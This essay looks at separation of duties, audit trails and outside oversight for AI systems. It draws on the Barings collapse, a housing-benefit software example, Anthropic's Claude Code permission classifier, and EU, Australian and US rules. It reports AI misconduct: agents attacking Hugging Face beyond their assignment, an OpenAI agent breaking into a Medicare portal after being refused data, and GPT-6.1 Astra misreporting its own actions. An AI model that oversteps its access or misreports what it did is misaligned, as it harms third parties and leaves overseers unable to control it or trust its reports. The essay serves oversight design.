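AI doesn't fit easily into Clark and Wilson's model. An expert can certify an ordinary program by reading and testing it. Nobody can yet read a large AI model that way, and it may respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing. So it is safer to treat the AI as a clerk with limited rights to use approved programs than as an approved program itself.

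The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the aim is to make it harder for people to abuse their access without an accomplice. Organizations also have to check permissions across all their systems, because two permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous when one person holds both.

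### How one trader ruined a bank

The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost more than £800 million. Trading firms normally have dealers make the trades and a separate back office settle and record them. A dealer who wants to hide a loss then has to get it past people who have no reason to help him.

Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement for Barings in Singapore. He concealed losses of £200 million while reporting a profit of £102 million for 1994, about a tenth of the bank's total, according to Ethical Systems' *Case Study*. His managers in London believed that he was making nearly risk-free profits from small price differences between markets. The Independent reported that he was in fact speculating on Tokyo stocks and bonds, with nothing to limit his losses.

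The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) says that at one point in early February Leeson had recovered all his losses since the start of the year. He incurred most of the final net loss in the last two weeks of February.

Barings also had an approval gate, because its Singapore office had to ask London for the money to cover its trades, but London kept sending it. According to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the UK Parliament, the official inquiry concluded that these requests were inadequately supported and that more thorough testing by the London auditor would probably have revealed this.

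The bank had records too. An exchange issues a margin call, a demand for a deposit, when it thinks a trader may lose money. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* reports that details of these calls reached another part of the group every day.

Internal auditors reported the main fault in July 1994, when they noted that Leeson was both trader and back-office manager, but Barings' managers ignored the warning, according to Pirani's *Case Study*. The outside auditor of the Singapore company described its controls as satisfactory. The Chancellor told Parliament that this assessment was hard to reconcile with the lack of separation between the two roles.

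Leeson's apparent success probably discouraged questions. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors Australia, Singapore at times accounted for as much as 20% of the bank's published profits. The chairman found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". An institution could easily make the same mistake with AI by checking its most successful tool the least.

### Six jobs for one change

Suppose a government department pays housing benefit to two million households. Parliament decides that tenants may earn £120 a week before they lose any benefit, instead of £100. The department asks an AI system to change the software that calculates the payments.

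The AI's draft makes a small mistake by dividing monthly wages by four to get weekly wages. A tenant who earns £500 a month then appears to earn £125 a week and loses some of her benefit. She actually earns about £115 a week (£500 × 12 ÷ 52), which is below the limit at which her benefit is reduced.

The department could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who does it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
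| Request | A policy official, who cites the new law | Write or release the software |
| Draft | The AI system, working on a copy with invented tenants | Reach live payments or alter the tests |
| Check | Testers, who work out example payments from the law | Edit the draft |
| Approve | The senior official responsible for payments | Approve a change that she requested |
| Release | Operations staff, using software that accepts only the approved version | Alter that version |
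| Review | An auditor from outside the department's management | Do any of the earlier jobs |

The testers have a good chance of catching the mistake because they start from the law and calculate what each example tenant should receive. If they started from the draft and the AI's explanation of it, they too might find dividing by four reasonable.

Each approval should cover one exact version of a draft. A standard calculation can turn the finished draft into a short code, or *fingerprint*, that changes if even one character does. The senior official approves the draft with that fingerprint, and the release software rejects any other. If the AI system then improves the draft, the new version has to go back to the testers.

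The department also has to build these limits into its computers. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July noted that the company was outside their assignment and carried on anyway. If the AI system's account has no access to live payments, the department doesn't have to rely on the system to follow an instruction.

Correcting a spelling mistake on a form doesn't need all these controls, and one drafter and one approver are enough. Emergencies need a faster route. If the live system starts paying the wrong amounts at midnight, the department could let one engineer restore the last approved version alone and have the auditor check it the next morning. This is safer than letting one engineer release something new, because the restored version has already been approved.

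Separation also gives little protection if a director can dismiss everyone involved, which is why the auditor in the table works for somebody else.

### When two checks fail together

Suppose the department checks every draft twice, and each check misses 10% of the faulty ones. If the checks fail independently, both will miss 1% of the faulty drafts (10% of 10%), or 10 out of every 1,000.

If the checks share a blind spot, such as a misunderstanding of monthly pay, that makes both fail on the same 5% of faulty drafts, 50 drafts get through. Each check still misses 100 in total, so it misses another 50 among the remaining 950. Both miss about 2.6 of those 950 by chance. In total, about 53 faulty drafts, or 5.3%, now get through, although each check is as accurate as before.

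A third check with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would also miss the first 50 drafts. A person who misses 30% of faulty drafts for unrelated reasons would reduce the 53 to about 16, so a less accurate checker can be more useful than another copy of an accurate one.

Assigning two duties to two copies of one model doesn't separate them, even if the department gives the copies different accounts and job titles, because both are likely to misread a law in the same way. A model from another developer is a better choice for the second duty, though models from different developers also had similar leanings in Trabelsi and colleagues' tests.

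Giving the checker different information also helps. Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, can use an AI *classifier* to decide whether to allow an agent's next action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands. But the classifier was a Claude model too, so it and the agent may still share faults from their training.

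### How many actions can people check?

Suppose the department's agents also take 10,000 actions a day, such as changing an address, sending a letter or adjusting a payment. If each check takes five minutes, checking every action takes about 833 hours. If each reviewer can work carefully for six hours a day, the department needs 139 reviewers. Checking 1% of the actions would require two.

Checking a random 1% of actions rarely stops a particular harmful one. If 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the reviewers have about an 18% chance of seeing any of them that day. Random checks are much better at revealing common faults. If a mistake affects 3% of actions, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including it, and the department can then search for the other cases.

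To stop more individual harms, the department could have software screen every action and send the suspicious ones to people. If the software flags 80% of the harmful actions and the reviewers stop 75% of those, the department stops 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, or 12 of the 20 harmful actions, and the other 8 go ahead. The combination does worse than either step alone because both steps have to work to stop an action, whereas with two full checks either one can catch a fault.

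The number of reviewers needed depends largely on the number of false alarms. Anthropic measured the error rates of a fast filter and of the full classifier, which reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags. The table applies those rates to the department's 10,000 actions, assuming every flagged action goes to a person.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Flags per day | Reviewers needed |
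|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | About 867 | About 12 |
| Full classifier | 0.4% | 17% | About 56 | 1 |

With the full classifier, the department would need about 11 fewer reviewers, but roughly three harmful actions a day would get through instead of one. With the fast filter, only about one flag in 46 would point to a real danger, which would make it hard for reviewers to stay alert. The figures for missed actions are uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of agents going too far.

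### What happens to review when AI speeds up

A good reviewer may do worse when the work piles up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer chose to measure output by counting *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting.

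By April 2026, the company's active developers were averaging 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. There were also more active developers, so the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request was longer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
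|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

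Quality didn't fall suddenly. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. A software company can also reverse a bad feature the next day, but a tenant who wrongly loses her benefit may miss the rent before anyone notices.

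The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what its developers spent on it, so other companies may see smaller changes. Open-source projects provide some similar evidence. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, though an organization would normally want the opposite.

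People who review AI's work sometimes help to write it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people often steered an AI agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Steering can improve the draft, but someone who guided it is no longer a separate checker. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Reviewers may therefore be giving the AI-written changes they examine at least as much attention as other changes.

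### Approving one command after another

People have even less time to think when an agent asks permission for each command. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

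Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Using both the testers and the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. These are small numbers, but they suggest that people and the classifier had trouble with some of the same commands.

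The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake couldn't hurt them, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. An engineer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her company's records. Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But people who choose the classifier may use Claude Code for different work.

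According to Anthropic, 62% of users had already weakened the gate themselves, either by turning off the requests at some point or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about the commands it runs on their computers. People have a strong reason to remove a gate that interrupts them hundreds of times a day.

### Choosing where work should stop

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to run commands. Some probably rejected plans just because they wanted something different, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they found more mistakes. But people seem to think harder when they have a real choice to make.

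The benefits department could therefore ask its senior official to approve the plan for changing the income rule and then the finished version, but not every file the AI opens. It needs both approvals because, as OpenAI noticed with long tasks, a series of acceptable steps can produce a result that nobody would have approved.

For everyday work, the department could set approval gates according to the possible harm. An agent can correct an address without permission, since a clerk can easily change it back. Stopping someone's payments or giving an agent new permissions should require a person's approval. The department also needs a limit on totals, such as 500 adjusted payments a day. Otherwise an agent could reduce 40,000 payments one at a time without needing approval.

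Anthropic made the classifier the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also reports that business customers who use the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests, which gives companies a commercial reason to drop manual approval even for high-stakes work.

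Singapore published guidance on these choices in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), says organizations should limit agents' autonomy and access, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval. According to Mondaq, organizations should also divide responsibility clearly among decision-makers, product teams and security staff, and put suppliers' duties into contracts.

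Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the current edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and revised it in June. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says the update includes best practices and case studies on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias. An organization that follows the guidance still has to work out how many cases each official can examine properly.

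US guidance for agents is less complete. In a project begun in July 2025, NIST (2025) plans to adapt its security controls to several kinds of AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. A draft outline published in January (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI. Organizations that use agents currently have to adapt the general controls themselves.

### What the record should contain

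A useful audit trail lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. For the benefits change, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority | The new law, and the policy official's request |
| Instruction | The exact text and documents that the AI system received |
| Version | The model and its settings, and the fingerprint of the draft |
| Action | The 14 lines it changed, the files it read, and one attempt to open live payments, which the system refused |
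| Approver | The senior official's name, and the fingerprint of the version she approved |
| Time | When each step happened |

The audit trail should include refused attempts because they may be the first sign of a problem. The software around the AI should write these entries, since the AI's own account may be wrong. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't always accurately disclose what it had done.

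Each agent also needs its own account. If agents use an official's login, the log might record 4,000 address changes under her name, and nobody could tell which ones she made.

Authority is the hardest item to record correctly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Permission for one action also doesn't cover every similar action later.

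The problem grows when one agent gives work to another, because the second agent receives an instruction that looks fully authorized even if the first agent made it up. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the work when one agent hands it over and again when the results come back. The department's log should connect every instruction to the person who originally asked for the work.

### Keeping the record honest

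Leeson could falsify his results because he controlled the books. NIST's catalogue guards against this by barring the staff who control access to a system from also running its audit functions. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* adds an option to require two authorized people before anyone moves or deletes audit records. Organizations should consider rotating this duty so that the same two people have less time to collude.

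Fingerprints can also reveal changes to the log if each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's, which shows where to look. The department can send the latest fingerprint to the outside auditor every evening so that nobody can quietly rebuild the whole log. This proves that the entries haven't changed since they were written, but not that they were true.

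Even a complete and accurate log leaves out important information. If it shows that the senior official had the draft open for only four seconds before approving it, there is good reason to question her. But if she had it open for four minutes, the log can't show whether she read it carefully or answered the telephone. It also can't show why the AI divided by four. Investigators of the July attack learned a lot from the agents' written reasoning, but such text may not match the computation that produced an action.

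Some harms leave no entry in the log. If the software never considers a tenant for a benefit she should receive, there may be no action to record. The department could find such cases by comparing its log with appeals, complaints and visits to a sample of households. If a minister orders a cruel change, the log may show only that six people did their jobs correctly.

To learn whether its reviewers are reading the drafts, the department can occasionally send them one with a known mistake and count how many catch it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags. The release software must refuse the test drafts even if everyone approves them. If reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes in the morning and 50% in the late afternoon, the department knows that six hours of reviewing is too much.

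Someone also has to read the log and act on it. At 10,000 actions a day, the log grows by more than three million entries a year, so the auditor can't read them all. Emergency releases, unusually fast approvals and refused attempts to reach live payments are good places to start. The department's best results are worth checking too, since nobody looked hard enough at Leeson's. Barings' auditors found his double role seven months before the bank collapsed, but they couldn't make the bank's managers respond. The benefits auditor would have a better chance if she could stop the next release until she got an answer.

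## What can outside overseers see and stop?

An internal auditor can delay a release only as long as the people above her allow it. If the directing institution's leaders are the problem, someone outside it has to find out what they are doing and have the power to stop them. That could be a legislator, a judge, a regulator or an independent auditor.

### What an organization leaves in view

Suppose a parliamentary committee suspects that the health agency is using its outbreak-tracking tools to follow political opponents. The committee can ask for the ten-year plan and check which projects don't fit it. It can read the accounts and ask why the computing bill doubled before an election when there was no outbreak. It can find out who approved each project and call that person to give evidence. A single AI agent in the agency's place might leave far fewer records, and the committee would have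 nobody to question.

Australian legislators used some of these advantages after an OpenAI agent got into a government website in June 2026. In November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A parliamentary committee also questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew in from the United States and began with an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

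### What stays hidden

A lab can use a model for its own work without selling it, so outsiders may not know that the model exists. The agent in the Australian case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Governments can also classify their work, which keeps it from the public and most legislators.

Intentions are even harder to inspect, because leaders may never write them down. AI tools could make this slightly easier. A director can tell a trusted official privately what she wants, but she has to give a tool an instruction that the system can record. That instruction may still omit her reason for ordering the task, because it only has to describe the task itself.

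Even complete records may be too large to search. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, a rate of over $180 million a year, to have AI models look for incidents in about 50 petabytes of its own data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A regulator with full access would need a similar budget or have to rely on the company's search.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

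OpenAI's agent had the modest task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health body and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of the program files and settings, and left a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

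Information Age's timeline shows how long the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's security team found the breach in a review of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI, but not the Australian government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, which runs the portal, and later its minister and the country's signals intelligence agency |

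OpenAI had a written record of the breach by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. It emailed its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff saw it the next afternoon during a daily check. They took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Direct contact with the company's leaders hadn't helped either. The deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the government heard about the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

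OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the breach, but it doesn't seem to have been plotting to hide it. Kwon said the company had wanted more facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that can fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027. The review also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

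A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had had to report within three days of finding the breach, Australia would have known by about 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the breach. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also doesn't require the company to look for incidents. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had let it report a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. A law could require such monitoring as well as prompt reports.

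The review recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because he thinks AI companies are almost too rich to fine. Enforcing any of these laws would require competent investigators, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them. Australian police hadn't opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

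### What European regulators can inspect

Under the EU's AI Act, an organization's duties depend partly on what it uses AI for. Assessing who should receive public benefits counts as a high-risk use, but advising a health ministry on its ten-year plan does not. The strictest duties therefore cover many bounded tasks that affect particular people, but not the choice of an institution's long-term goal.

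Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running, override their output and stop them. The organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

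These people work for the organization, so outsiders have to check that they can do the job. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, national authorities can see a developer's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. But in July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The same amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

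The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2026. It can begin by demanding information, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the foundation of the system. If the answers are insufficient, or a scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. The office may also ask about the company's internal tests and safeguards.

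The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators access to the source code, the model's *weights* (the numbers adjusted in training), and the computers that run it, as well as any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off records of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months.

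Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, if the Commission has preliminary evidence of a violation, it can order a company to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

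These powers are strong over models that companies sell but weaker over a model that a lab uses only for its own research, because keeping that model off the market does not stop the lab from using it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI, so an order that blocked only sales would not have stopped it.

### Audits that companies arrange themselves

The US government has relied more on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models, prevent them from hacking, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls, and an independent board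 committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, auditors see what the company agrees to show them and can't halt anything themselves. The board committee has more power, but it is part of the company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The companies also have a lot of freedom over the audits, since the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

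There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because companies know their own systems well and can change a test in a week, while a legislature might need a year. The six companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. But OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory incident reporting. Kwon said the company had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary disclosures, and that a law would set clear expectations.

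Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but accountants have already faced the same question. In the year before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent for AI auditors.

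Some state legislators have proposed firmer rules. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These audits can reveal poor controls, but they are a slow way to find incidents. If the auditor came every January, a breach in June could go unexamined for seven months, much longer than OpenAI took to tell Australia.

In California, AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct, which would give the state some oversight of them. Another bill from that year, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Its original version would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

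SB 813 would have encouraged developers to seek inspection, but also to look for the most lenient inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave their best ratings to many that later failed. A certifier under SB 813 could also have withdrawn its approval, but could not have turned off the model. The developer would have lost its legal protection, which might have stopped sales but not necessarily internal use.

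### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such *embedded evaluators* could see much that an annual auditor would miss, because they could examine a model while only employees were using it, watch how managers responded to a warning, and hear an engineer's doubts before someone edited them out of a report.

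Evaluators who stayed on site could also follow up on what they found. The METR and Redwood Research investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face had no time to check carefully why the agents had joined it. An evaluator still there a month later could ask for more records or have the company repeat an experiment.

Embedded evaluators' power to intervene depends on their agreement with the company. If they can only advise, the company can ignore their advice and continue the training run. If they can also speak to a regulator without the company's permission, the regulator may be able to act. The company could still end a voluntary arrangement as soon as it became inconvenient, which is one reason to require the evaluators' access by law.

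US bank supervisors have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, where the examiners may come to see problems as the bank does. Moving examiners to a different bank every few years reduces this risk, but each newcomer then has to learn how the bank works. Evaluators of AI labs would face the same trade-off between independence and knowledge because the labs change so quickly.

### When the government directs the AI

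A regulator can fine OpenAI because it doesn't answer to the company. But the regulator, police and prosecutors may all answer to the same leaders if a government directs the AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which include some of the most dangerous uses.

In the Medicare case, the Australian government was the victim and still controlled much of what the public learned. Services Australia, which had missed the breach, helped with the official review. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister said the full report showed that the country's protections were really good, but the public had no way to check. The released messages show that the agency's head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to agree not to reveal the breach unless both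 sides consented. A government that had misused AI itself would have much stronger reasons for secrecy.

Courts can order a government to stop, but usually only after someone sues. Anthropic could challenge the US defence department because it knew what the department had done to it, whereas people under secret surveillance don't know they are being watched. When lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a US surveillance law, the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2013 because they couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. If the health agency's director tracked her opponents, they might never learn enough to sue. A law could help by requiring a judge's approval before the agency gave its tools certain tasks, such as following a named person's phone.

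Inspectors general, who investigate US government departments from within, can act without waiting for a victim to come forward. They can obtain internal records, question staff and report to Congress. With a complete audit trail, an inspector could notice that a series of tasks, each harmless by itself, had together tracked a leader's opponents. But inspectors general usually can't order a department to stop, and a president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

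A legislature can stop a programme by refusing to pay for it. It could also fund an agency's AI tools only if a committee can inspect the task records, including the secret ones. But secrecy limits what the committee can do with what it learns. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry to learn how their government was interpreting a surveillance law. He knew the details but couldn't reveal them, and most people learned about the mass collection of phone records only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. If AI tools replace most of the staff, fewer people will be able to leak anything.

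Foreign inspectors have the advantage that the government can't dismiss them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991 it mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Countries later agreed on rules that let inspectors visit more sites. Inspectors of AI could look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity, and count the chips inside. This would help enforce limits on computing power like those Aguirre wants.

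Counting chips doesn't show what a government uses them for, since the same machines can design a vaccine or track protesters. To find out, foreign inspectors would have to read records of the tasks, and few governments would show a rival that much. A country's own parliament can demand those records without giving them to a rival, if its members have the staff and tools to understand them.
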